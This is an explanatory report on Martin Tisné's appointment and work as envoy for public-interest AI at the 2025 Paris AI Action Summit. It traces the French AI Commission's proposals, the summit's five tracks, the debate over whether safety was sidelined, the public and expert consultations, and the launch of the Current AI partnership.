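# Martin Tisné's appointment as envoy for public-interest AI at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

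## How Tisné came to be an envoy (2023 to 2024)

Martin Tisné is the chief executive of the AI Collaborative, the artificial intelligence (AI) programme of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. In 2024 France made him one of five thematic envoys preparing the AI Action Summit, the international meeting that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Each envoy led one of the summit's work tracks, and Tisné's was public-interest AI, the organisers' term for AI that serves society, with data, models and tools that many countries and organisations can use. His track led to a new partnership, Current AI. Kahn (2025) reported the partnership's initial commitments in the Fortune article *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* the day before the launch. Current AI (2025) introduced Tisné as its founder in its launch release.

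### The earlier summits and Bouverot's appointment

The Paris summit was the third in a series. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and centred it on catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, or future systems escaping human control. A few companies agreed there to let governments test their models before release. South Korea hosted the second, largely online, in May 2024, and 16 companies signed voluntary commitments there to identify and manage the risks of their systems. In *AI Action Summit*, the French Foreign Ministry presented Paris as building on both.

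The French nevertheless wanted a different emphasis. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, wrote that the British summit had helped set the tone of the global conversation, with strong American support. He saw a chance for France to change that tone, though he thought it still had to sharpen its alternative. The French summit's name was also unsettled in July 2024. The Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024* (2024), an order lending the summit's secretariat a part-time budget adviser, still called it a summit on the safety of AI ("sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle"). A day later, the host of the Washington AI Network podcast said in *Episode 25* (2024) that President Macron had appointed Anne Bouverot to lead what the French were calling an AI Action Summit.

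Bouverot has a doctorate in AI but spent most of her career in telecommunications. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot*, she worked for 20 years at the operator Orange, then ran the GSMA, the world association of mobile operators, and in 2017 co-founded a foundation on the effects of AI on society. One of Macron's aides phoned her early in 2024 to offer her the post, which was unpaid. At the time, she co-chaired the French AI Commission, an expert body advising the government, of which Tisné was a member.

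### Tisné's career before the summit

Most of Tisné's earlier work concerned government transparency. He studied at Oxford and the London School of Economics and, according to geopolitique.eu's *Martin Tisné*, was vice president of Luminate, another Omidyar philanthropy, before he took over the AI Collaborative in November 2023. Paris Peace Forum's *Martin Tisné*, a speaker biography for a yearly conference on global governance, credits him with founding the Open Government Partnership alongside the Obama White House and helping it grow to more than 70 countries. Governments that join the partnership make public commitments on openness and work on them with civil-society groups. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, and several governments were involved, so "founding" may overstate his role.

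According to the same biography, Tisné initiated the International Open Data Charter, the G7's open-data charter and the G20's commitment to open-data principles. He founded and led the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, through which the largest funders of open government worked together. He also co-founded Publish What You Fund, a campaign for transparency in foreign aid, and Integrity Watch Afghanistan, an anti-corruption organisation. On AI, he sat on the board of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profits, and advised several heads of state, whom the biography does not name. It describes the AI Collaborative's purpose as helping to regulate AI on democratic principles and giving the public a voice in that regulation.

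Tisné also had a connection to Macron independent of Bouverot. The biography also lists him as co-chair of the Global Tech Thinkers. Mike Bracken, a member of the group and co-founder of the consultancy Public Digital, mentioned "President Macron's Global Tech Thinkers group" in Public Digital's *Reframing the AI debate*, his reflections on the Paris summit. Bracken did not describe what the group did or how often it met the President, so the title is evidence of little more than access to Macron's circle. The Forum filed the biography under its 2023 programme, next to a session on AI governance "from public infrastructure to democratic governance" (translated from French). If the text dates from that year, Tisné was co-chairing the group before Macron had picked anyone to prepare the summit.

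### The French AI Commission and its proposals

The government set up the Commission in September 2023 to propose ways of putting France at the forefront of AI. The economist Philippe Aghion chaired it with Bouverot. Its 13 other members included Tisné, the Meta scientist Yann LeCun and Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, and all of them served in a personal capacity. The members and their rapporteurs met weekly, 23 times in plenary session. Bouverot and Tisné would therefore have been in regular contact for some months before the Commission reported in March 2024.

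Most of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report, *AI* (2024), is about France, covering training, computing power, access to data, and a public investment of €5 billion a year for five years. In the last chapter, which is about the rest of the world, the commission's members counted at least fifty international AI initiatives and found that none had the resources or the legitimacy to govern the technology. They thought talk of existential risk had prevailed at the British summit, where France had argued for recognising the benefits of AI as well as its risks. They took for granted that France would host a summit in late 2024 or early 2025, and they made three large proposals for it.

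The Commission's first proposal was a World AI Organization, which a coalition of like-minded countries would found by treaty. It would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, assess the state of knowledge about AI much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate, and choose priorities for projects of global interest. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half of the seats, and individuals from research, private bodies working in the general interest, companies, and territories would hold the other half. The Commission rejected the model used in air transport, where airlines and states have separate organisations, because a few very large AI companies would have too much influence in a body of their own. It also rejected a purely intergovernmental organisation because private companies do much of the research and spread the technology.

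The second proposal bears most directly on Tisné's later work. The Commission suggested that France promote an International Fund for Public Interest AI with a budget of about €500 million a year. The fund would pay for free and open-source AI services, independent research, and innovations in fields such as health, science and the environment. The members gave four reasons for keeping it apart from the World AI Organization:

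- A body that sets standards would have a conflict of interest if it also financed projects.
- Choosing and monitoring innovative projects takes financial expertise of a particular kind.
- The fund would live on donations, while the organisation would live on dues.
- A separate fund could give more room to participants other than states, through a board on which they would sit.

The third proposal, "1% AI", was a solidarity mechanism under which everyone investing heavily in computing power would commit to allocating 1 per cent of it to developing countries. The Commission added, more briefly, that France could promote international funding for AI commons, meaning shared resources, above all data.

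The proposal for a World AI Organization did not reach the summit. Another thematic envoy, Henri Verdier, was responsible for governance, and the organisers took nearly the opposite position from the Commission. They wrote in the press kit of the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit that a single governance initiative was not the answer and that countries should coordinate the initiatives they already had. The press kit's description of the public-interest track covers data, open models and citizen participation, and does not mention "1% AI". Tisné himself told Kahn that the bottleneck for AI public goods (datasets, open tools and models that others can reuse) was data rather than computing power, which would make a levy on computing power a lower priority.

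Like the fund the Commission proposed, Current AI was to finance open and public-interest projects and draw on donors outside government. The sums were also similar. Kahn reported that Current AI hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, or $500 million a year, and the Commission had proposed €500 million a year. But the Commission had in mind an annual budget and a companion to a treaty organisation, while Current AI began with a total of $400 million and no such companion. Neither the organisers, in the press kit, nor Kahn traced Current AI back to the Commission's fund. Bouverot and Tisné had both put their names to the report, so it seems likely that they brought the idea with them, but this is an inference.

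The report may also have influenced the summit's structure. Besides global governance, the Commission listed four areas in which the Paris meeting could advance cooperation: AI for the common good, innovation and an open ecosystem, the future of work, and safe and secure systems. Together with governance, these correspond closely to the five tracks that the organisers later set up. It is hard to say how much Tisné contributed to this, because the members gave the report their general approval as a majority consensus and did not record who had argued for what.

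### The title and the date

The press kit gives Tisné's title as "Summit Envoy for Public Interest AI". A handbook on AI from the French United Nations association (AFNU, 2025) gives it in French as "envoyé du Sommet pour l'IA d'intérêt général". Kahn called him "France's special envoy for public interest AI", which obscures the difference in rank between him and Bouverot, who was the special envoy. The French government's press release of 29 November, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), calls her "envoyée spéciale du président de la République" for the summit, and the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, used almost the same words in the record of her hearing.

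Bouverot acted in the President's name and answered for the whole event. Tisné was the summit's envoy for one subject, with the same status as the other four thematic envoys, Sana de Courcelles, Guillaume Poupard, Roxanne Varza and Verdier. The thematic envoys were responsible for coordinating contact groups, in which governments, companies, researchers and civil-society organisations worked on each track. A steering committee with representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions set the groups' general guidelines. The press kit does not specify a line of command between Bouverot and the thematic envoys, although the titles leave little doubt that Bouverot was senior.

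It is less clear when Tisné took the role. No public announcement of his appointment has come to light, nor has a letter of mission, the document in which a French president or minister sets out what an appointee is to do. He was probably appointed after Bouverot, who was named early in 2024, since it would be odd to appoint a thematic envoy before the person in charge. Shortly before the summit, the organisers wrote that a dedicated team had been at work for almost a year, which means it started around the spring of 2024. The Paris Peace Forum biography does not mention the envoy title, which is to be expected if it dates from 2023.

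The contact group on public-interest AI began its work in June 2024. Since the envoys led these groups, Tisné was probably in place by then or soon after, although officials may have convened the group first and given him the title later. The earliest dated event that lists him as envoy is CAS Strategies' *Global Action Forum*, held in Washington on 21 October 2024. It was an invitation-only meeting for officials and civil-society representatives, mostly from developing countries, and Bouverot was also among the speakers. The hosts billed Tisné as "Public Interest Envoy to the AI Action Summit", but they wrote their account after the meeting and could have updated the titles. He was most likely appointed in the spring or early summer of 2024, and probably by October at the latest.

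### Why Tisné

Nobody involved seems to have published a reason for choosing Tisné, and it is unclear who chose him. Macron appointed Bouverot, but the organisers wrote in the press kit only that the thematic envoys "have been tasked" with their work, without saying by whom.

Tisné had sat on the Commission under Bouverot, co-chaired a group associated with Macron, and spent much of his career bringing governments, donors and campaigners into joint ventures, several of them about open data. His seat on the Commission looks like the most direct route to the job, but it cannot have been a requirement, because none of the other four thematic envoys appears among the Commission's members or rapporteurs.

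Tisné's experience is a second possible explanation. The organisers wanted a large project with public and private backing, and he had done similar work in helping to build the Open Government Partnership and a consortium of donors. He also ran a philanthropic programme with money to give, the AI Collaborative, which became one of the funders of Current AI. We can only guess whether Bouverot or the Élysée had that money in mind in 2024, but his past work fits the task well enough to explain the appointment without it.

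## What the public-interest track was asked to do, and its place among the five themes

The best public source for Tisné's mandate is a page in the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit's press kit, which the organisers prepared for the summit week of 6 to 11 February 2025. The track had been running for about eight months by then, so the page describes the job at that point, which may differ from his original assignment.

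### Three problems and a platform

The organisers argued on that page that AI, on its current course, would lead to three problems:

- Inequality would grow between those who control AI and those who use it.
- Progress would stay with a small circle of private companies. Fewer kinds of organisation would take part, and countries with no hold on the technology would lose some of their sovereignty.
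- Societies would miss chances to solve major problems, such as fighting cancer, because public-interest projects were fragmented and data was scarce.

France's solution was a new global platform to incubate public-interest AI. It would develop data, open models (which others can download and adapt) and citizen participation as common goods that any state or organisation could reuse. Some resources would be open to everyone, while access to others would be controlled. Elsewhere in the press kit, the organisers added open-source tools and the training of future specialists. They presented the project partly as a response to emerging and developing countries, which had asked for AI services and skills without losing their independence.

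The organisers did not match each kind of common good to a problem, but the links are fairly easy to infer. Shared data mainly addresses the missed opportunities. Open models address concentration, since a ministry or a small company can adapt an existing model instead of renting one from a large supplier. Citizen participation addresses the gap between those who control AI and those who use it. Tisné wrote about this gap in the press kit, saying that AI models would affect how many women find work and whether researchers discover treatments for incurable diseases, and that society as a whole should make such choices. The *Charter for the official recognition of Side-Events of the AI Action Summit*, which set the rules for groups that wanted official status for their own events, likewise says that people should decide democratically how AI is developed, who uses it and for what, and whether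 to use it at all.

Cancer can serve as a worked example, although the organisers did not spell one out. Suppose ten hospitals in different countries each hold scans from a few hundred patients with the same rare tumour. None has enough to train a reliable detection model, and each labels its scans differently. A shared project could pay for a common format and combine the scans in one collection. Researchers would have to apply to use it because the scans are medical records, and the organisers presumably allowed controlled access for cases like this. A team could then train a model on the whole collection and publish the model, and other hospitals could adapt it to their own patients and equipment. Patients and the public would have a say in who may use the records and for what purpose.

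Bouverot cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of what public data can do. DeepMind trained it on a public database that biologists had been filling for decades. AlphaFold is good evidence that shared data leads to scientific progress. But one of the world's largest technology companies made the most of that database, so AlphaFold is poor evidence that shared data spreads power more widely. Open data helps everyone, including the companies already ahead, so the case against concentration rests more on the open models and on who governs the data.

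### How the mandate changed

On the Washington AI Network podcast of 19 July 2024, about seven months before the summit, Bouverot described public-interest AI as the summit's main deliverable. She wanted to be able to tell people in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and parts of Europe that they could take part in AI, and that the summit would help with access to computing power and data, and with training. By training she meant practical help with what a country wanted to do. She said she heard this request wherever she travelled. She also said the team was still consulting, so her list was probably provisional.

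By November, computing power had become a minor part of the plans. In a note to the other EU governments dated 26 November 2024, the French Foreign Ministry listed three possible main deliverables for the summit. One was a global platform to build AI skills and capacity, "partnered with other solutions on computing capacity or expertise", so the computing power would come from elsewhere. The press kit's page on the track does not mention computing power. It does include citizen participation, which Bouverot had not listed in July, alongside data and open models.

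The project's form also became more definite. On 5 February 2025, Bouverot told the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee that the summit would announce a foundation to support databases and open-source tools. Tisné described it in Computer Weekly as a financial vehicle that would give direction to public financing.

The organisers gave no reason for dropping computing power. One likely reason is that Tisné saw data as the real bottleneck, and another is cost. At the same committee hearing, Benoît Tabaka of Google France said that a company developing AI models had to raise tens or even hundreds of millions of euros, largely to pay for computing. Buying computing power for many countries could have used up a new foundation's whole budget.

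Computing power returned in the summit's final declaration. According to the French text, which the Gendarmerie nationale reproduced, the public-interest initiative would support projects in data, model development, openness and transparency, auditing, computing, talent, financing and cooperation. The press kit is probably a better guide to what Tisné's team intended, because dozens of governments had to accept the declaration and long lists are common in such documents.

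### The other four tracks

The table below describes the other tracks. The aims follow the one-line summaries in *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Akin, and the planned work comes from the press kit.

| Track | Envoy | Aim | Planned work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Dialogue on AI that improves productivity and well-being at work | A network of observatories to track AI's effects on work |
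| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Lasting innovation across the economy, notably in the cultural industries | A project for public-interest innovation; efforts on copyright, reliable news and sustainable AI |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Trust that rests on a scientific consensus about safety and security | Open technical solutions, common standards and a review of companies' earlier safety commitments |
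| Global AI governance | Henri Verdier | An effective and inclusive international framework | A survey of existing arrangements and an enlarged meeting of the Global Partnership on AI |

Varza's track was the most similar to Tisné's. Its project for public-interest innovation would bring AI to more languages, countries and sectors and make it easier for small innovators to enter the field. Almost the same description would fit Tisné's platform, and the organisers did not make clear whether these were one project or two. Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety To Action*, treated the two themes together, as attempts to open AI to governments and innovators outside the United States and China.

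Tisné's track also overlapped with the cultural side. The regulatory news service MLex reported a plan for an independent third party to hold news organisations' data, which it could sell or share openly with public researchers. Tisné's track wanted more shared data too, but this plan also allowed for paying publishers.

The trust track's open technical solutions were also, in effect, AI public goods. On 10 February, during the summit, ROOST (2025), a new non-profit, announced that it would build shared safety infrastructure and help protect young people online. Its founding partners included OpenAI, Google, Discord and Tisné's own organisation, the AI Collaborative. François, in *Launching ROOST*, described the open tools as a shared commons for digital platforms and developers of all sizes, and put the initial funding at $28 million. Neither announcement assigns ROOST to a track, and it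 would have fitted either Poupard's or Tisné's.

Tisné's track overlapped less with the remaining tracks. De Courcelles's group looked for tools that avoid sex discrimination in hiring, which is close to Tisné's example of women finding work. Verdier's track dealt with the 119 countries that, by the organisers' count, belonged to none of the major international AI initiatives, and his task was to give them a voice in the rules. Tisné's platform would presumably serve many of the same countries by providing resources they could build with.

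### One phrase for a track and for the whole summit

The organisers also used "public interest" to describe the aim of the entire summit. In the side-event charter, they wrote that France was inviting leaders to Paris to lay the foundations for AI in the public interest, and that the summit's overarching objective was to "define, build and deliver critical, open public ecosystems and infrastructures" for AI. Akin's briefing uses almost the same sentence to describe the aim of the public-interest track alone.

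Other official texts are no more consistent. In its November press release, the French government listed AI in the public interest as one of five themes, then promised that the summit as a whole would serve the general interest. A French Foreign Ministry memo describes the whole week of events as strengthening AI in the general interest. On its English web page about the summit, the ministry calls Tisné's theme "Public Service AI", which is probably a loose translation but could be read as meaning software for government offices. The participants' closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in English, refers generally to actions "to advance the public interest".

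Public-interest AI had a broad sense, which included workers' rights, energy use and safety, for which Tisné was not responsible, and a narrow sense, which meant the platform and its common goods. Bouverot seems to have meant the narrow sense when she called it the main deliverable in July 2024, because she had just introduced it as one of "a few tracks". Her remark is therefore fairly strong evidence that Tisné's track mattered more to the organisers than most of the others.

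The broad sense appears again in the press kit's account of the trust track. The organisers wrote that safety and security were central to trust, and that trust was "a prerequisite" for their overarching aim, public-interest AI. In principle, this made safety a condition for everything else, but many observers thought the organisers had demoted it in practice.

### The dispute over safety

Bouverot explained the change of name from "safety" to "action" on the July podcast. She said that safety tends to focus on risks and so to "prevent people from being on the front foot". After two summits, the organisers also wanted to show that they were not meeting just to meet. She doubted that talk of frontier models (the most advanced systems) or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) meant much to ordinary citizens. She preferred to discuss how AI could help detect cancer, change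 education or deal with climate change.

A few days later, Pouget wrote that France had "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control. He linked this to the French AI Commission, which suspected that rules justified by those risks would protect the leading American companies. France still had to sharpen its alternative view of AI's dangers, and he suggested including the concentration of power. Two of the three problems in Tisné's mandate concern the concentration of power, so his track, though the optimistic part of the programme, also contained much of France's alternative view.

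DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), a consultancy's analysis, calls public-interest AI a "partial substitute" for the safety agenda and notes that open-source AI, which was central to the public-interest track, brings new security risks. A criminal can download and adapt an open model as easily as a health ministry can, and the developer cannot take it back afterwards. Openness reduces dependence on a few companies, but it also removes a point at which someone could stop misuse. People will tend to accept that trade-off if they worry more about concentration than about dangerous capabilities.

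In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli reached a similar verdict on the summit as a whole. She found that safety had apparently disappeared from the official documents and was discussed mainly at side events. Many companies had kept the safety promises they made in Seoul, but none presented its safety framework in Paris, and they showed new products instead. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the summit a setback for managing AI's risks worldwide.

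Before the summit, Bello (2025) set out the requests of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, in *Recommandations de FLI pour le Sommet pour l'Action sur l'IA*. She asked for a discussion among independent experts of how AI might escape human control, a live demonstration of dangerous capabilities, and a joint test of an advanced model by two countries' safety institutes. She also proposed splitting future summits in two, with one part on governing general-purpose AI, mainly for the countries and companies able to build it, and another on wider public-interest opportunities. Finally, she recommended that France create an independent AI foundation, with a fund for small models that use good data for specific public-interest purposes. This was very close to what Tisné was preparing, so her disagreement with the organisers was about the priority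 of safety and hardly concerned his project.

Birhane's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* welcomed the five themes as progress over the earlier summits but complained that the summit overlooked market concentration, corporate power and state surveillance. The organisers had named concentration as a problem in Tisné's mandate, so her criticism applies more to their response, which offered alternatives to the large companies' products but put no limits on the companies themselves.

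Bouverot replied to the safety advocates that the summit needed balance. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," she said in an AFP report carried by The News International. She also said there was no evidence at the time that AI might escape human control. The trust track still included work on risks. The organisers planned to review companies' existing commitments, though not to seek new ones, and to address cyberattacks, other malicious uses and the manipulation of information. They also scheduled an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts would work through simulated crises. In July, Bouverot had said that national safety institutes should continue testing and that the results should be public, except for national security tests. Neuillé noted that France announced INESIA, its equivalent of a safety institute, a week before the summit.

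This was a substantial programme, but the organisers' own priorities support the critics. France's November note listed three possible main deliverables: open and inclusive AI, sustainable AI, and global governance. None was specifically about trust. The two concrete initiatives Bouverot described to the deputies in February were the public-interest foundation and a coalition for sustainable AI. Trust's absence from both lists is odd if it was a prerequisite for public-interest AI.

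The organisers could have connected the public-interest work to safety more directly. Before the summit, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested that countries receiving help with AI could commit to good safety practice in return. The press kit attaches no such condition to Tisné's platform. The closest link is in the final declaration, whose mention of auditing and transparency made some of the work of checking AI systems part of the public-interest initiative.

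## Who was consulted, and how much it counted (June 2024 to February 2025)

Tisné's main channel for consultation was the contact group on public-interest AI. By the week of the summit, it had more than 200 members and had met three times since June 2024, according to the summit's press kit. The organisers expected each contact group to work with its envoy on its part of the summit's results, and they planned for Tisné's group to keep meeting as the initiative took shape.

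The press kit does not include the agendas of the three meetings or the names of individual members, although the organisers wrote that they had posted the membership of all five groups on the summit's website. India belonged to every group, including Tisné's. The European Commission and EU governments also took part in the contact groups, but the organisers did not specify which ones.

A group of 200 is too large to draft anything together, since even if everyone attended a two-hour meeting and shared the time equally, each person would have 36 seconds to speak. The detailed work probably happened between meetings, in writing or in smaller conversations. The organisers mentioned consultations on this track with dozens of countries and hundreds of companies and civil-society organisations. No minutes have come to light, so it is hard to tell what the members changed.

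### Consultation for the whole summit

The other official figures cover all five tracks. The steering committee met five times and included about 40 countries and international institutions, along with people from universities, companies and civil society. More than 700 people took part in the five contact groups, so Tisné's group had over a quarter of the total if the two counts are comparable. More than 500 organisations attended the organisers' five meetings for civil society, and the envoys travelled to gather recommendations from governments, companies and philanthropies.

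The French Foreign Ministry's web page about the summit gives different numbers, with "some 30" countries and institutions on the steering committee and more than 800 people in the contact groups. The second figure may be a later count, or the ministry may have confused two groups, since Bouverot wrote in the press kit that her team had involved 700 stakeholders in the working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil-society organisations. One organisation could appear in several of these totals, so their sum would overstate how many took part.

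### The call for projects

The organisers also counted a "Public Interest AI call for projects" as a way to take part. The Paris Peace Forum ran it from 3 September to 7 October 2024. Applicants submitted existing projects to be shown at the summit, so the call was more of a competition than a consultation. Despite its name, it covered most of the summit's subjects, including work, culture and governance.

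The Paris Peace Forum's *Call for AI Projects* (2024) set seven conditions. Applicants had to be organisations, had to have at least two people available to prepare and present the project, and could not ask the Forum for funding. The project had to use AI for the public good within one of the summit's themes, have reached at least a pilot stage, and have an international side. It also had to be a specific action, which ruled out pure research and general frameworks.

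A selection committee then judged the eligible projects on feasibility, credibility, likely impact and relevance to the summit, and tried to balance regions and themes. It chose 50 of 770 applications. The Paris Peace Forum announced them on 16 January 2025, a month later than planned, without naming the committee's members.

The applications came from 111 countries and the winners from 28. The Forum placed 22 of those 28 in the Global South. Those 22 countries had 24 projects, while the United States, France, Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Canada had 26. But the Forum seems to have listed projects by the applicant's home country, since CervicAId, which uses AI to screen for cervical cancer in Africa, appears under the United States.

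Some of the winners came close to Tisné's idea of AI public goods. Mozilla Common Voice gives communities tools to build open collections of speech and text in their own languages. Others applied AI to a particular public problem. DISHA, a United Nations project, compares satellite images from before and after a flood or earthquake to find damage and direct aid, according to a team member in GZERO Media's *Groundbreaking AI projects showcased at AI Action Summit in Paris*. The committee also chose a proposal to create a fund for AI in African languages, although projects were supposed to be past the design stage.

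The winners received a stand at the summit, a chance to speak, and the Forum's label, but no project funding. They had to pay for their own travel and accommodation unless they got a grant, for which non-profits from the Global South had priority. OpenMined presented its winning project, on the transparency of algorithms, to government and industry leaders, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*. This exposure was useful but gave the winners no say in what Tisné's platform would do.

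### The public consultation

The public could take part through an online consultation that asked, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" Five bodies organised it: Make.org, which runs such consultations; The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI governance; the AI & Society Institute; the French National Digital Council; and a Sciences Po centre on technology and global affairs. Capgemini, AXA and Fathom supported it. On its project page, Make.org promised to analyse the answers and present them to the summit's working groups.

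Participants could submit short proposals and vote for or against other people's, or stay neutral. Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) counted 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes between 16 September and 4 November 2024. Make.org accepted 502 of the proposals. Those with more than 60 per cent in favour entered the "consensus zone", and those with less than 60 per cent in favour and more than 15 per cent against entered the "controversy zone". The analysts then removed borderline cases and grouped similar proposals, which left 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

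The most popular ideas were about controlling AI. According to Make.org's results page, 86 per cent agreed with monitoring AI's expansion and better defining its role in society, 85 per cent with common ethics and global governance, and 81 per cent with stronger legal frameworks.

Support for public-interest AI, Tisné's subject, was more mixed. Participants liked the idea of AI for medical diagnosis. They also wanted more money for research on bias, and under that heading they asked for research in the public good and independent access to models. But "Address public interest issues through AI", which included creating tools and sharing them globally, was one of the nine controversial ideas. Another was making AI accessible to as many people as possible, for instance by making it free. A proposal that public institutions create AI for major social and environmental causes had 47 per cent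 for and 36 per cent against. A proposal to stop using AI had similar support, with 49 per cent for and 39 per cent against.

I would not read this as public opposition to Tisné's platform, which the question did not describe.

Participants seem to have preferred specific uses, such as diagnosis, to broad ambitions. The Future Society similarly concluded that people favoured targeted use where AI had clearly shown its value.

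The sample also has serious limits. Participants chose to take part, and they were older than the population. People aged 55 and over cast 53 per cent of the votes but make up 42 per cent of the population, while people aged 35 to 44 cast only 8 per cent, about half their share of the population. Make.org took its population figures from INSEE, the French statistics office, so the comparison shows at most how closely the voters resembled the French population. Each proposal received about 200 votes on average. Even in a random sample of that size, a result near 50 per cent could be off by seven points either way, and self-selection adds further error that can't be calculated.

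The Future Society consulted experts separately. It heard from more than 200 people in universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, the organisers' account of both exercises, sets out five priorities:

- governance that includes civil society and the Global South, with international scientific cooperation on AI risks
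- shared safety standards, with a report card on companies' commitments and clear thresholds for oversight
- a global initiative on AI education, and a task force on disruption to jobs
- a "GreenAI Leaderboard" and mandatory efficiency standards
- public-interest uses of AI, particularly in healthcare, climate action and countering disinformation

Only the last of these is mainly about public-interest AI, and it names sectors rather than shared datasets or open models. The timing also limited the consultation's influence. Make.org dated its report 21 November 2024, when the contact group had been working for five months. Five days later, France sent other EU governments its note listing a global AI platform as a possible deliverable.

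### Complaints about the process

Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank on digital policy, held three seminars on AI governance in 2024 and published its conclusions in *AI Governance* (2025) just before the summit. The paper divides decision-making into five stages: setting the agenda, drafting, validation, implementation and review. Civil society usually has most influence at the beginning and the end, and least at validation, when those in charge approve the decision. The think tank also found that policymakers rarely tell consultation participants how they used the answers.

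This describes Tisné's track fairly well. Outsiders could suggest subjects and comment through the contact group, but the project depended on governments, foundations and companies agreeing to pay for it. The organisers did not mention any vote by the contact group on the final plan.

On 5 February 2025, Renaissance Numérique complained that scarce funding, opaque selection and the risk of being used for show kept civil society from taking part effectively in AI governance. It asked the summit's organisers for three measures, the first being open and public procedures for choosing civil-society members of expert groups. The complaint was general, and its examples were standards bodies and the European Commission, so it is not direct evidence of how Tisné chose his contact group.

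The organisers replied that the summit was "unprecedented in its inclusiveness", and they could point to the numbers and the published membership lists. The lists partly address the complaint because they show who was in each group, but they don't show how the organisers chose the members. Bouverot told deputies that the Grand Palais could not hold everyone who wanted to come to the summit, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025).

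The critics had some access. Renaissance Numérique, The Future Society, Wikimedia France and four other organisations held an official side event on 11 February, where they asked participants whether the summit had meaningfully involved civil society. Their invitation, Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI Governance* (2025), acknowledged that the organisers had invited some civil-society groups into the core discussions. Digital Journal reported that Mozilla took a similar view afterwards, finding the summit more inclusive but wanting non-profits, activists and community leaders to have "a real seat". Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, written after the next summit in India, was harsher and found that the whole series lacked coherent organisation.

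### Which proposals reached the results

The table compares what people asked for in the consultations with what the track produced at the summit, which is one way to test how much the consultations counted. It draws on the final declaration's passage on the public-interest initiative, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, and on Current AI's aims, as stated in its launch release and reported by Euronews (2025).

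| Request | Who made it | Result in Tisné's track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to AI services and skills | Emerging and developing countries | Included: technical assistance, training and computing |
| Better auditing and transparency | Experts | Included in the declaration and in Current AI's aims |
| A say in how AI is designed and governed | People consulted around the world, according to Bouverot | Partly: Current AI promised public engagement |
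| Environmental rankings and mandatory efficiency standards | Citizens and experts | Partly: Current AI planned to measure environmental impact |
| A global AI education initiative | Citizens and experts | Partly: general support for talent and capacity building |
| A report card on companies' commitments | Citizens and experts | Absent |

The report card would have fit better in Poupard's trust track, so its absence does not show that Tisné ignored it. The partnership also could not impose mandatory standards, because it could fund projects but had no power to regulate.

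The matches are weak evidence of influence, because several of the ideas predated the consultations. The French AI Commission had proposed its fund three months before the contact group began, and Bouverot was calling public-interest AI the summit's main deliverable two months before the online consultation opened.

Auditing may be an exception. OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* describes the organisation's advice to the expert consultation on ways to check AI systems while protecting privacy and intellectual property. Auditing later appeared in both launch texts, but many other organisations were also asking for it, and neither text credits the consultation.

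Citizen participation is a somewhat better candidate, since it seems to have entered the plans only after July 2024. Bouverot said that by the time of the summit, people around the world had told the organisers they did not want to be passive consumers of AI. But giving the public a voice was already an aim of Tisné's AI Collaborative, so he may well have added it without being asked.

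## What the track delivered, from February 2025 to late 2026

Current AI, the non-profit partnership that came out of Tisné's track, launched in Paris on 11 February 2025, the second day of the summit. Its launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), announced a $400 million investment from the French government, the AI Collaborative, and other governments, foundations and companies.

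They divided the work into three areas. Under "data", Current AI would widen access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education. "Openness" meant promoting standards and tools that others could use and adapt. "Accountability" covered transparency, auditing and public engagement.

The MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, described the five-year goal of $2.5 billion as a total in *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, so the first $400 million seems to count towards it. That would leave $2.1 billion to raise.

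### Promises of money and promises of support

Current AI sorted its backers into four groups, and only the first clearly promised substantial money.

| Group | Members at launch | What they promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core partners | AI Collaborative, French government, Google, MacArthur Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Salesforce, Ford Foundation | Money |
| Country partners | Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia, Switzerland | Support for the partnership and for public-interest AI; no public sums except France's |
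| Supporters | Hugging Face, Instacart, Norrsken Foundation, Pleias, Sakana AI | No public sums; probably less than the core partners |
| Champions | Eleven people, mostly founders or heads of technology companies | Signatures on an open letter |

The best count of the governments is nine, including France, though sources differ. Current AI's release lists nine country partners but elsewhere refers to eight governments, leaving out France. Kahn also counted France and eight others. Computer Weekly reported nine governments but named ten, adding India. That would have been an easy mistake, since India co-chaired the summit and belonged to Tisné's contact group.

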